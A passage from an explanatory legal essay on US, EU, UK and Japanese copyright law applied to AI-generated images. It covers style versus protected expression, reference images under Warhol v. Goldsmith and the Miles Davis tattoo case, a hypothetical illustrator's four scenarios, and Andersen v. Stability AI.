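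Other posters mentioned in the case better show what happens when an artist borrows only the idea and manner. Many people had published views of other places drawn the way Steinberg drew New York. Columbia argued that Steinberg had lost his right to complain by tolerating them. Stanton replied that there was no evidence that any of them infringed. None was a close copy, so they took at most Steinberg's idea. An AI-generated view of Chicago in Steinberg's manner would resemble those posters more than Columbia's, unless the model also copied his blocks and buildings.

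Judge Stanton said that a plaintiff who proves access needs to show less similarity, though he thought the resemblance in this case was strong enough anyway. The Ninth Circuit abandoned that rule in 2020, so an illustrator suing there can't make up for a weak resemblance by proving that her pictures were in the training data.

Authors Alliance sees similar weight given to style in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020), a case about a book that put *Star Trek* characters into Dr. Seuss's world. Treating the case as protecting a style would be a stretch, because it was mainly about fair use and the Ninth Circuit pointed to copied poses and "every red hatch mark" in particular drawings.

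In a newer dispute, Alcon, which owns rights in the film *Blade Runner 2049*, claimed that an AI-generated picture Tesla showed for 11 seconds at a launch event copied the film's character, setting and mood. The picture shows a man in a long coat, seen from behind, looking over orange-lit ruins. In a tentative ruling, the judge let the infringement claim against Tesla proceed on the theory that someone had fed images from the film into a generator. That theory concerns copying at the input, so the ruling is weak support for the idea that copyright protects a film's mood.

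### Glass jellyfish and thin protection

A recognisable manner does much less to support a copyright claim when it comes mostly from the subject and the medium. Richard Satava, a Californian glass artist, made sculptures of brightly coloured jellyfish inside clear glass. Christopher Lowry, an artist in Hawaii, began making similar ones. He admitted seeing a picture of Satava's sculptures in a magazine and examining one that a customer had brought in for repair. People often confused the two artists' work.

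Satava won an order stopping Lowry from making glass jellyfish sculptures that resembled his, but the Ninth Circuit reversed it in *Satava v. Lowry* (2003). The court held that Satava could not stop others from depicting typical features of jellyfish, such as rounded bells, trailing tentacles and upward swimming, or from surrounding a coloured form with a clear, tapering layer of glass, as glass artists commonly do. Nor could he stop them from combining these elements in the obvious way. A combination of unprotected elements is protected only if there are enough of them and the artist's selection and arrangement are original enough.

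Satava kept rights in the choices that neither nature nor glassmaking dictated, such as the curls of particular tendrils, the arrangement of certain colours and the unusual shape of a bell. The court called this a "thin" copyright, which protects only against virtually identical copying.

Steinberg and Satava both faced imitators who knew their work. The main difference is how much freedom each artist had. Steinberg made up a street and could have drawn it in countless ways, while anyone who puts a lifelike jellyfish in glass will end up with something like Satava's. A realistic wildlife painter or botanical illustrator is therefore in a weaker position against an image generator than a cartoonist is. An AI-generated heron in reeds may look just like the painter's work but share only the bird, the reeds and a common way of painting them.

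### Why a character is protected in a new scene

A new picture of a well-known character can infringe even if no earlier picture has the same pose or setting, because the character's recurring appearance and traits are part of what the author expressed. In *Walt Disney Productions v. Air Pirates* (1978), underground cartoonists had put Mickey Mouse and other Disney characters into new adult stories. The Ninth Circuit held that the drawings infringed Disney's copyrights even though the stories were new.

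In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), the same court set out three requirements:

1. The character has physical as well as conceptual qualities.
2. It is delineated clearly enough to be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears.
3. It is especially distinctive and has some unique elements of expression.

The character in that case was the Batmobile. Mark Towle sold replicas of the car, whose design had changed considerably between comics, television and film. The court still found it to be a consistent character because of its bat-like look, crime-fighting role and advanced equipment.

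Copyright does not protect every recurring character. In *Daniels v. Walt Disney* (2020), the creator of the Moodsters, five colour-coded characters that each represent an emotion, sued over the film *Inside Out*. The Ninth Circuit ruled against her because linking colours to emotions was an idea, which copyright does not protect, and because the Moodsters' appearance and names had changed too much between versions. An illustrator's recurring heroine could go unprotected for the same reason if only her red hair and sad eyes stay the same.

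Studio Ghibli's soft skies, rounded faces and lush fields are free to use under these rules, so a user may turn a photograph of her grandmother into a Ghibli-style picture without taking a protected character. But a huge, grey forest spirit with pointed ears, a wide grin and chevrons on its belly is Totoro. He would very probably meet the three requirements in an American court, and a picture of him waiting for a tram in Lisbon could infringe even if it were in charcoal rather than Ghibli's style.

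A prompt that names a studio could produce one of its well-known characters even if the user didn't ask for one, much as naming Van Gogh produces swirling skies. The film companies suing Midjourney rely on copyright protection for characters. According to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2025* (2025), their complaint includes dozens of allegedly infringing pictures, some showing characters from Marvel and *Star Wars*.

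### The Hachette book covers

An artist who has no distinctive character to rely on has to find enough protected expression in the pictures themselves. Robert Santora, a freelance artist, made covers for ten novels by the American romance and thriller writer Sandra Brown. Her publisher, Hachette, redesigned the covers for reprints. *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations* (Weld, 2025) reported his claim that the company used AI to derive the new covers from his.

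AI was less central to the dispute than the headlines suggested. Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) points out that Santora's original complaint mentioned AI once, as an example of the "techniques" Hachette might have used. Hachette replied that its own designers had made the covers.

In July 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed Santora's claims because he had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The "For Now" in the headline suggests that the judge left room for an amended complaint. Santora can also appeal, according to Plagiarism Today.

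The dismissal shows that the way an image was made does little by itself to help a plaintiff. Proof that a designer had put Santora's covers into a generator would help to establish actual copying, but Santora would still have to show that the new cover resembled his own in protected ways. That is difficult with romance covers. Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI* lists their usual elements as dramatic lighting, striking couples, flowing fabrics and bold typography, which a court would normally treat as conventions of the genre.

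### A photographic "look"

A lawsuit over car photographs is the clearest pending test of where style ends and protected expression begins. EVOX Productions licenses photographs of nearly every car model sold in the United States since 2000. In July 2026, it filed suit in a California federal court against several companies, including Stability AI (the company behind Stable Diffusion), the video and image company Runway, and the art-sharing site DeviantArt. In its *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026), EVOX objects both to training on its photographs and to the pictures that these three companies' tools produce.

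EVOX bases its claim about output on a combination of choices. It photographs each car against a seamless white background, at a set three-quarter angle and from the height of the top of the wheel wells. Its pictures have soft-edged shadows under the car, grey reflections along the sides and no distracting reflections in the windows. The company says that photographers could choose from an almost infinite range of angles, distances and lighting, yet the AI tools repeat this combination "across every make and model". It sets six of its photographs, starting with one of a 2021 Ford Explorer, beside each tool's version of the same car.

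On 12 October 2026 the three companies asked the court to dismiss the case. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), Stability argues that EVOX is trying to own a photographic "look" made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. Runway and DeviantArt make similar arguments. The court has not yet decided, and the hearing is set for 11 January 2027.

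EVOX anticipated the objection in its complaint. It claims rights only in its original selection and arrangement of choices such as a white background or a three-quarter view, not in the individual choices. Tangle succeeded on appeal with this kind of claim, and EVOX strengthens its own by naming particular photographs and listing what they share with the output.

The claim in *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018) looks weaker than Steinberg's. A photographer sued over his picture of the basketball player Michael Jordan leaping towards a hoop, because Nike had staged a photograph with the same basic idea and a similar pose. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim. It accepted that copyright can protect a photographer's selection and arrangement, but not general concepts, even in combination. It found that Nike had made its own choices about the details of the pose, the setting and the composition.

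EVOX's list is also fairly general, and parts of it look like a method, which section 102(b) excludes from protection. EVOX itself describes its studio as a solution to unwanted reflections. It also emphasizes consistency, but if a tool gives every car the same angle and lighting, that is good evidence that it learned a recurring manner and weaker evidence that it copied the expression in any one photograph. A generated Explorer that matched the registered photograph highlight by highlight would be much better evidence of such copying. EVOX Productions' *Complaint* (2026), from its separate suit against Midjourney, says that customers seek out the company's pictures for their "distinctive aesthetic", which is close to a definition of style.

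### Recognisable elements in Europe

The EU's Court of Justice gave less weight to overall impressions in *Mio/konektra*, decided on 4 December 2025, which joined two furniture disputes. In the Swedish one, the design firm Asplund said the retailer Mio had copied its dining table. In the German one, the maker of USM Haller, a shelving system of chrome tubes and coloured metal panels, sued konektra, which sold matching parts.

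The court held that a judge must identify the creative elements of the protected work, meaning those that reflect the author's free choices and personality, and decide whether the other product reproduces them recognisably. Two products may give the same overall visual impression without infringement, since that impression is not the test. The court was interpreting EU copyright law as it applies to useful objects, but its reasoning draws on the general concept of a work and should apply to pictures too.

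An artist in Europe who could point only to a shared total concept and feel would therefore have a weak case. The EU rule is more generous to artists than the American one in another respect. The degree of a work's originality doesn't affect how much protection it gets, so there is no equivalent of Satava's thin copyright. A European judge would still exclude the parts of a glass jellyfish that nature or glassmaking dictated. But if the curl of a tendril was a creative choice and a rival reproduced it recognisably, the rest of the rival's sculpture would not have to be virtually identical for it to infringe.

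British courts compare particular works too. In January 2025, the English High Court said in the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI that a claim over output from text prompts needs a case-by-case comparison. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, each generated picture must be compared with a specific Getty work to see whether it reproduces a substantial part of that work. Getty eventually dropped the claim.

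## Pictures made from a reference image

Someone who generates a picture from a reference image has plainly used that image, because they uploaded it. This largely proves actual copying, but not infringement. The result may be a derivative work, which requires the first artist's permission unless it is fair use. The leading American cases on reference pictures concern a silkscreen and a tattoo, both made from photographs without AI. Courts will probably apply the reasoning in those cases to image generators.

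### What "based upon" means

Section 101 of the US Copyright Act defines a derivative work as one "based upon one or more preexisting works". Its examples include translations, film versions, abridgments and art reproductions, and the definition also covers any other form in which a work may be "recast, transformed, or adapted".

Taken literally, this would cover much ordinary art. Silbey and Subotnik (2024), in *What the Warhol Court Got Wrong*, give the example of a painter who has never seen an octopus up close and consults photographs before painting one. The painting is based on the photographs in the everyday sense, but nobody would expect the painter to need a licence to show how many arms an octopus has.

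The House committee that reported on the 1976 Copyright Act said that an infringing derivative work must incorporate part of the earlier work in some form, so a piece of music inspired by a novel would not normally infringe. In *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), a dispute over the film *E.T.*, the Ninth Circuit likewise required substantial copying from the earlier work. The copied material must also be protected expression. If copying a style were enough to infringe, the adaptation right would give artists the control over styles that section 102(b) denies them.

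In *Mirage Editions v. Albuquerque A.R.T.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit found that a company had made unauthorised derivative works by cutting pictures out of an art book and gluing them to tiles, even though nobody had made a new copy. Silbey and Subotnik cite the case as a sign that lawyers disagree about whether every derivative work is also a substantially similar copy. But the case doesn't extend the right to control derivative works to mere inspiration, since each tile carried the whole picture.

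Whether a generated picture is a derivative work therefore usually depends on substantial similarity. Calling it a derivative work matters more once a defendant claims fair use. The statute lets the owner control works that "transform" the original, while judges favour uses that are "transformative". Because nearly every adaptation adds something new, courts need a way to distinguish transformative uses from adaptations the owner controls, and the Supreme Court tried to provide one in a case about a portrait of Prince.

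### Warhol's portraits of Prince

In 1981 the American photographer Lynn Goldsmith took a black-and-white studio portrait of the musician Prince. Three years later her agency licensed it to *Vanity Fair* for $400 as an "artist reference for an illustration" to accompany an article. The invoice, which Silbey and Subotnik reproduce, allowed the illustration to appear only in the November 1984 issue, once at full page and once at under a quarter of a page, and granted no other rights. The magazine hired Andy Warhol, who made a purple silkscreen from the photograph, and it credited Goldsmith for the source.

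Warhol made 15 more works from the same photograph without Goldsmith's knowledge. When Prince died in 2016, *Vanity Fair*'s parent company, Condé Nast, paid the Andy Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put one of them, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a commemorative magazine. Goldsmith received nothing. She saw the cover and told the foundation she thought it infringed her copyright, and the foundation sued her for a ruling that it did not.

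The trial judge found fair use. The Second Circuit reversed, holding that Warhol's works were substantially similar to the photograph as a matter of law and that none of the four fair use factors favoured the foundation. It said that a transformative work needs more than "the imposition of another artist's style" on a picture that remains recognisable underneath. That statement may be the most useful part of the dispute for anyone who restyles an existing picture with AI.

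The foundation did not contest similarity any further. It asked the Supreme Court to review only the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use, and lost by seven votes to two in *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). Justice Sotomayor's majority opinion reasons as follows:

1. Fair use depends on the particular use that the copyright owner complains about. Here that was the foundation's licensing of *Orange Prince* to Condé Nast in 2016, not Warhol's work in his studio in 1984.
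2. The photograph and the licensed print had substantially the same purpose. Both were portraits of Prince used in magazines to illustrate stories about Prince.
3. The licensing was commercial, which counted further against the foundation.
4. With purposes so close, the foundation needed a good reason for copying this photograph in particular, and it had none.

The foundation mainly argued that Warhol had changed the picture's meaning by turning a vulnerable young man into an icon and commenting on celebrity. The majority was willing to assume that viewers could see *Orange Prince* that way. But it held that a new meaning was not enough by itself, because otherwise transformative use would "swallow" the owner's right to make derivative works. A film of a novel, for example, usually adds plenty of new meaning but still needs the novelist's permission.

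The Court contrasted Warhol with the rap group 2 Live Crew, whose version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" it had considered in 1994. A parody has to borrow from the song it mocks. Warhol's comment on celebrity had no particular bearing on Goldsmith's photograph. He could have made the same comment with another photograph, and finding hers helpful was not enough to justify using it.

### How far the Warhol decision reaches

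The Supreme Court expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had lawfully created, displayed or sold the original prints. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), a law firm, points out that the analysis would differ for a museum display or a sale to a collector. Whether a picture is fair can therefore depend on how it is used. Hanging a restyled photograph on the maker's bedroom wall is a different case from printing it on a magazine cover, though private use does not automatically make a copy fair.

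In *What's the Use* (2024), Peter Karol argues that the license the Court examined wasn't a use at all, because to license a work is only to permit someone else to use it and to promise not to sue. On this view, Condé Nast used the photograph when it printed the cover, and Goldsmith never brought Condé Nast into the lawsuit. His point has some force about who should have been in court. It probably makes little difference to an illustrator who both generates and publishes a cover, since that person makes the copies.

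Justice Kagan, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, dissented. Snell & Wilmer's *Supreme Court Holds Specific Use of Warhol's "Orange Prince" Not Fair Use* reports that she opened with disbelief that Warhol's "eye-popping silkscreen" was not transformative. Her dissent reproduces reclining nudes by Giorgione, Titian and Manet, and Francis Bacon's reworking of a papal portrait by Velázquez, to show how often great painters have started from someone else's picture. These examples are good evidence of how artists work, but they bear less on the case because the majority had tied its ruling to a competing magazine licence. They would matter more if a later court applied the ruling to the making of pictures in general.

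### Permission to use a picture as a reference

Silbey and Subotnik argue that the majority confused permission to use a picture as a reference with permission to make a derivative work. The majority treated it as obvious that photographers generally license others to make "stylized derivatives" of their work, and it took Goldsmith's 1984 licence as an example.

Painters have worked from photographs almost since photography began. Degas, Gauguin and Cézanne did so, and Toulouse-Lautrec had friends take photographs for him. Some of the resulting pictures follow the photograph closely and others hardly resemble it. On this account, permission to use a reference is a "ticket to entry" and is little guide to what the artist will produce. Someone may also ask for permission that the law doesn't require, or need it just to obtain the picture. Goldsmith's portrait was unpublished, so *Vanity Fair*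 could not have obtained it without her.

Silbey and Subotnik also attack the evidence. Goldsmith testified that she didn't know of any other time she or her company had licensed a photograph of Prince as an artist's reference. Her expert's report covered licences for uses such as book covers and packaging, but the excerpt before the Court didn't mention artist references. And someone had crossed out the word "reproduce" in the 1984 invoice, which they take as a sign that "use" meant something different.

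They are right that a licence can't show whether a later picture is derivative, because that can only be judged by comparing the pictures. If a licence could settle the question, an illustrator who cautiously paid for a reference would be worse off than one who used the same photograph without asking.

Whether the mistake changed the result is less clear. The Second Circuit had compared the pictures and found them similar, and the foundation no longer disputed this. The Supreme Court's opinion shows Warhol's print laid over the photograph. The finding of a shared purpose also did not depend on a market for artist references, because Goldsmith sold portraits of musicians to magazines and the foundation had licensed Warhol's portrait of a musician for the same use.

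The invoice is also weaker support than the crossed-out word suggests, since it elsewhere refers to "one reproduction only". Silbey and Subotnik argue that the invoice's limits applied to *Vanity Fair*, not to Warhol. But Warhol's permission came through the magazine, and a licence for one illustration in one issue is hard to read as permission for 15 further works.

They would prefer judges to compare the pictures in detail, as courts did in two older fair use cases. In *Blanch v. Koons* (2006), the artist Jeff Koons had scanned a woman's legs from a fashion photograph, turned them to hang downwards, added a heel to one foot and placed them among other legs in a huge painting. The Second Circuit thought the painting had an entirely different purpose from the photograph.

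In *Kienitz v. Sconnie Nation* (2014), a company had used a photograph of a mayor to make T-shirts mocking him. It removed the background, reduced the face to flat areas and turned it lime green. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Chicago, found that little was left of the photographer's work besides a hint of a smile and the outline of the face, which copyright does not protect. A snapshot taken in the street would have worked just as well. Warhol also flattened and recoloured a face, but his print kept far more of Goldsmith's portrait.

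### The Miles Davis tattoo

Jeffrey Sedlik, the photographer who served as Goldsmith's expert, later had his own dispute over an artist's use of his work as a reference. In 1989 he had photographed the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis with a finger to his lips. Sedlik chose Davis's clothes, adjusted his hair, lit his face against a black background and arranged his fingers to suggest a series of musical notes.

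In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known on television as Kat Von D, offered a trumpet-playing friend a free tattoo of Miles Davis. He sent Jeff Sedlik's photograph of Davis to her assistant. Von Drachenberg traced it, made a stencil from the tracing, transferred the outline to his arm and did nearly all the shading freehand with the photograph beside her. Her shop described the result online as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

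Sedlik sued, and the case went to a jury in January 2024. The jurors inspected the tattoo on the friend's arm and decided that it was not substantially similar to the photograph. They decided the same about the traced sketch and four social media posts. Four other posts showed Von Drachenberg at work with the whole photograph in view. She conceded that these were similar, but the jury found that they were fair use.

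In January 2026, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel affirmed the verdict in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*. The panel would not second-guess the jurors on the intrinsic test, which concerns "total concept and feel". Because a plaintiff has to pass both the intrinsic and extrinsic tests, the panel never reached the extrinsic one.

Two of the three judges thought the law had forced them to reach the wrong result. Judge Johnstone listed the choices Sedlik had made that reappeared in the tattoo, including the finger pose, the styled hair, the lighting and the angle of view. A group of tattoo artists had told the court that the change of medium explained every difference between the two works. Johnstone thought that a jury's job was "to find facts, not feelings", and that the intrinsic test had let jurors give weight to trivial differences.

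He added that the test is lopsided. A defendant can use the extrinsic test to overturn an infringement verdict based on elements that nobody owns, but a plaintiff has no equivalent remedy if the jury overlooks copying of protected elements. The Ninth Circuit has never reversed a verdict against a plaintiff on the intrinsic test. Judge Wardlaw proposed dropping the test. She worried that ordinary observers may almost never find the same "feel" in works of different media, such as a photograph and a tattoo.

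The jury had some grounds for its verdict. Nobody owns Davis's face, and Von Drachenberg had left out the black background and most of the clothing and changed the hair to suggest movement. The trial judge inferred that the jurors thought she had copied only unprotected elements. That explanation is hard to accept for the traced sketch, and it is hard to reconcile with the pose, which Sedlik had arranged finger by finger.

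On 9 June 2026 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case en banc (before a larger panel) and vacated the January opinion. Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports that Sedlik's lawyer asked the judges to end the intrinsic test. The judges heard the argument in the autumn and have not yet ruled.

Abolishing the test would help artists whose composition someone has kept while changing the medium or the mood, because jurors could no longer reject the claim on feel alone. Artists who can show only a shared mood or manner might do worse. Johnstone acknowledged that the test's vagueness occasionally lets plaintiffs win over similarities that copyright doesn't protect.

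### One lighthouse, four requests

Suppose an illustrator called Nora Petrie has painted a lighthouse at night. The tower leans to the left over four crooked cottages, a staircase winds round the outside, and a rowing boat hangs from the gallery. The sea lies in flat teal bands with scalloped edges, and the shadows are grainy. She uses the bands, the grain and the teal in most of her pictures, but the arrangement of leaning tower, staircase and hanging boat appears only in this one.

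Four people want a picture like hers. The first types "a lighthouse at night by Nora Petrie". The second uploads the painting as a style reference and asks for a tram depot in snow. The third uploads it as the starting image and asks for the same scene in watercolour at sunrise. The fourth trains a LoRA on thirty of her pictures and then prompts it. Under US law, the likely answers are:

| Request | What someone copied | Is the output substantially similar? | Is it a derivative work? | Fair use |
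|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her name in a prompt | Her pictures in the training data, if the developer collected them | Usually not | Usually not | Not needed for an output that shares only her style |
| Style reference for a tram depot | The whole painting, at upload | Usually not | Usually not | Needed for the upload, with a reasonable chance |
| Starting image, composition kept | The whole painting at upload, and much of it in the output | Very probably | Very probably | Weak, unless the new picture comments on hers |
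| LoRA trained on thirty pictures | Thirty whole pictures, and perhaps parts of them in the LoRA | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | Needed for the training set, and harder than for a single upload |

A person who types Petrie's name into a prompt copies nothing directly. Any copying took place when the developer trained the base model, and that training raises a separate fair use dispute. The generated image will probably show a different tower above teal bands, and anyone may paint a lighthouse in her style.

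But the prompt combines her name with her subject, which makes it riskier than a request for a tram depot. If Petrie is best known for one lighthouse painting, a model might reproduce its outside staircase and hanging boat, much as Van Gogh's name tends to produce swirling skies. The user could then infringe without having seen the painting. If they sold the image as a poster, they would have little room to claim fair use, since her painting could serve the same purpose.

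The user has certainly copied the painting by using it as a style reference, but that copy is separate from the output. A snowy tram depot with scalloped drifts and grainy shadows takes none of the tower, cottages or boat. It is "based upon" her painting in the everyday sense, but it is not a derivative work. But style inputs don't always separate look from content cleanly. If the user turns the weight up and a rowing boat appears hanging from the depot roof, the output has started to borrow particular choices. One boat in a different scene probably wouldn't be enough for infringement, but a leaning tower with a winding staircase beside it might be.

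The third request looks least like style imitation, because the user wants to replace Petrie's ink and teal with watercolour and sunrise. It is also the most likely to infringe. If the program adds only a little noise to her painting, the new image still shows the tower leaning over the same four cottages, with the boat in the same place. The result is an adaptation of her picture in a different style, much as Warhol's print was an adaptation of Goldsmith's photograph.

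At a high enough noise setting, only a dark vertical shape above a pale band may survive from the reference image, and no one owns that. If the artist's expression survives, the user's changes don't excuse the copying, just as Columbia's additions to Steinberg's Manhattan didn't excuse what it had taken. But at least while the Ninth Circuit keeps the intrinsic test, a Californian jury might still decide that a sunny watercolour has a different feel from a dark ink drawing, as the jury did in the tattoo case.

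To claim fair use, the third person needs a reason to copy this painting rather than make or commission another picture of a lighthouse. Selling the watercolour as a print or a book cover would serve the same purpose as her painting. A parody of her cosy seaside scenes would have a better case, because it would have to evoke them. Keeping the picture on a personal computer would do less harm to her sales, but US law has no general exception for private copying, so the user would still have to justify the copy under the four fair use factors.

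With the LoRA, the result depends on what people ask for. A request for a tram depot will usually lead to the same result as with the style reference. A lighthouse is riskier, particularly if several of the thirty training pictures show the same tower. Each output needs its own comparison with a particular picture, and it is no defence that the model blended thirty of them. Petrie also can't win by adding up faint resemblances to all thirty without showing what protected expression they share.

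### Copies that never reach the output

A harmless output does not make the earlier copies lawful. An uploaded file of Petrie's painting reproduces the whole work, whatever the program then draws. Alcon relied on a similar theory to get its claim against Tesla past an early challenge.

Under Section 101, a copy counts only if the work is fixed in it for more than a "transitory duration". The Second Circuit held in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) that data held in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds did not meet that requirement. Working data inside an image generator may sometimes be too short-lived as well. A reference picture that stays in a user's account for days lasts long enough, and so does a folder of thirty training pictures on a hard disk.

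*Sega v. Accolade* (1992) is probably the best guide to fair use for such copies. Accolade, a video game company, copied Sega's programs in full to work out how to make games that would run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit said these intermediate copies could infringe even if the finished games did not. But it found fair use, because Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the programs' unprotected functional parts and no other way to reach them.

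A style reference fits that reasoning quite well, because the user copies a protected picture to get at its style, which is unprotected. But Accolade couldn't read Sega's code without copying it, while someone who wants teal bands and grainy shadows can often describe them in words. A painting is also more creative than the functional parts of a program, so the second fair use factor favours Petrie. The upload takes the whole work, which counts for her under the third factor.

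The fourth factor may depend on the kind of evidence that Silbey and Subotnik found so thin in Goldsmith's case. A picture of a tram depot doesn't replace a painting of a lighthouse, so the only sale Petrie might lose is a fee for using her painting as a reference. If illustrators seldom sell such licences, the harm is small and the argument for it is somewhat circular, since any unpaid use deprives the owner of the fee for permitting it. If a market develops, with standard prices and buyers who pay them, a court would have more reason to count the loss.

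The training set for the LoRA is harder to defend. The fourth person copied thirty whole pictures by Petrie, chosen because they were hers, in order to make more pictures that look like her work. In a base model, her pictures are a tiny share of the billions used for training. If the trainer sells the new pictures to publishers who would otherwise have hired Petrie, the first and fourth factors both seem to weigh against the trainer.

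The trainer's best reply is that copyright doesn't protect a style, so sales lost to pictures that copy only the style shouldn't count. Courts haven't settled how much weight that argument deserves. An art student who trains a LoRA at home to study how Petrie handles shadows, and then deletes it, is in a much stronger position. Posting the LoRA for others to download would weaken that position and also raise questions about the site that hosts it.

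### The Ghibli portraits

Within days of the launch of ChatGPT's new image generator in March 2025, people were filling social media with Ghibli-style portraits, many made from family photographs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his profile picture to one. The company temporarily limited how many images people could make because its hardware could not keep up.

When a user uploads a photograph and asks for a portrait in the style of Studio Ghibli, the photograph supplies the people, the pose and the composition. The style comes from the studio's name in the prompt and from what the model learned in training. The user normally uploads nothing by Ghibli, so the studio has little basis for a claim under US copyright law unless the picture includes a protected character or a recognisable shot from a film.

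The photographer may have the stronger claim. Family snapshots raise no difficulty when the person who took the picture uploads it. But people also converted wedding portraits, press photographs, film stills and well-known internet memes, which usually belong to somebody else. A restyled version keeps the arrangement of the people and the camera angle, and the Second Circuit's remark about imposing another artist's style describes it almost exactly.

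The strength of the photographer's claim depends on what the photographer contributed and how much of it survives in the new picture. Ghibli-style faces lose most of the original's lighting and texture, as the mayor's face did on the T-shirt in *Kienitz*. A restyled photo of a carefully staged group keeps more of the photographer's choices than a restyled passport photo would. Fair use would then depend on what the user did with the picture. Putting a restyled press photograph on a magazine cover is close to the use over which the Warhol Foundation lost its case. Sharing a restyled photo as a joke among friends is much further from that use, and few photographers would sue over it.

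In April 2025, a senior official at Japan's education ministry gave a similar answer about style when a member of parliament asked about the portraits. The official said that resemblance in style alone was not infringement, but that a court could find infringement if a picture was similar to an existing work and based on it. That October, a Japanese trade association whose members include Ghibli asked OpenAI to stop training its video generator, Sora 2, on its members' works without permission. The association objected to the copies made in training, which Japanese law treats differently than American law does.

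### Japan's guidance on small training sets

Japan has no general fair use defence, but Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act lets anyone, including a company, use works without permission for data analysis and other purposes that don't involve enjoying the thoughts or feelings the works express. Training an AI model normally qualifies. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

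Under the Agency for Cultural Affairs' 2024 guidance, the exception does not cover further training on a small set of works if enjoyment is one of the purposes, even alongside others. Someone who trains a model to reproduce all or part of the creative expression in those works has such a purpose and needs permission, but someone who wants the model to pick up only the creator's style does not.

That line can be hard to draw when the works all come from one creator. If many of Petrie's thirty pictures contain the same leaning tower and outside staircase, they share creative expression as well as a style, and training a LoRA to reproduce the shared parts falls outside the exception. If they share only teal bands and grainy shadows, the training may fall within the exception. The trainer's stated purpose doesn't settle the matter. According to the guidance, if a model frequently produces pictures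 similar to its training works, there is some reason to infer that its maker wanted that result.

The guidance applies the same reasoning to uploads. Article 30-4 can cover uploading the lighthouse picture to generate a tram depot in its style, but not to generate the same lighthouse at sunrise. An American court might well reach the same results, but it would have to weigh all four fair use factors, and the upload for the tram depot would be an infringement unless fair use excused it.

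The guidance's main view is that losing sales to many pictures that share only a creator's style does not amount to unreasonable harm, though some of the experts consulted thought it could in certain cases. The guidance is the agency's interpretation and doesn't bind Japanese courts. Someone who trains a LoRA at home for their own amusement may have a separate defence, because Article 30 permits copying for private use, but they lose that defence if they sell the pictures or publish copies of the training set.

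## Whether a trained model is itself a copy

The LoRA trained on Petrie's thirty pictures is a file of numbers, and so is the base model it modifies. If such a file is legally a copy of the training pictures, everyone who passes it on is distributing those pictures, even if no output ever resembles them. Artists have argued this about Stable Diffusion, usually alongside two other claims that are easy to confuse with it. The three claims are:

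1. **Training made copies.** The developer reproduced the pictures while collecting them and running the training program.
2. **The model contains copies.** The finished weights hold the pictures in some encoded form.
3. **Every output is a derivative work.** Whatever the model draws is based on the pictures in its training data.

A developer's download records could prove that training made copies, but not what the weights hold. Proving that the weights hold a picture usually requires extracting it from the model. The claim that every generated picture is a derivative work, whatever it looks like, would require only proof of training.

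### The copies made in training

The claim that training made copies is the easiest of the three to prove, because developers normally keep the downloaded pictures on a disk. Developers mostly respond that this copying is fair use.

They can also dispute who made the copies, and where. LAION lists only web addresses, so a company that builds its product on a finished Stable Diffusion model may never have downloaded the training pictures. Location matters because copyright law is national. In California, Getty accuses Stability AI of copying more than 12 million photographs to train its models. Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports that a judge let most of the suit proceed in April 2026.

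Getty had less success in England with a similar claim, because the training took place abroad. It pursued the claim through the trial but abandoned it in closing submissions. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court's ruling on the final order, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith dismissed the claim but had the order record how the claim ended. She did this so that nobody would later suggest the court had decided whether the training infringed.

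### Andersen v. Stability AI

The main American case on all three claims began on 13 January 2023, when the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in a federal court in California. They sought to represent a large class of artists. Their lawyers called Stable Diffusion a "21st-century collage tool". The complaint alleged that Stability had copied billions of pictures without permission, that Stable Diffusion contained "compressed copies" of them, and that everything it generated was a derivative work.

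In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint but allowed the artists to amend many of their claims. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their works. Only Andersen's claim that Stability had copied her registered works for training survived.

The judge found the allegation about compressed copies unclear. He asked the artists to explain whether they meant that the program contained actual copies or mathematical instructions for reconstructing pictures, and to give supporting facts.

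Judge Orrick was more doubtful about the claim that every output was a derivative work. The best argument for that claim establishes only a causal link, which is not enough for infringement. Each training picture slightly changed the weights, and the program uses those weights for every picture it draws, so every output depends partly on the whole training set. Orrick did not think the claim could survive without allegations of substantial similarity, and the plaintiffs conceded in their complaint that an output was unlikely to closely match any particular training picture. He also thought it implausible that every training picture was under copyright.

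Treating every output as a derivative work of all the model's training images would have odd results. A generated picture of a snowy tram depot would be a derivative work of billions of pictures, including unrelated ones such as photographs of shoes, and no one could get permission from all the copyright holders. This rule would also give artists control over styles.

The artists filed an amended complaint in November 2023. Seven more artists joined, including Greg Rutkowski, and they added Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. The new complaint focused more on the models themselves. It cited research in which Stable Diffusion had reproduced training pictures, and a statement by Stability's then chief executive, Emad Mostaque, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them.

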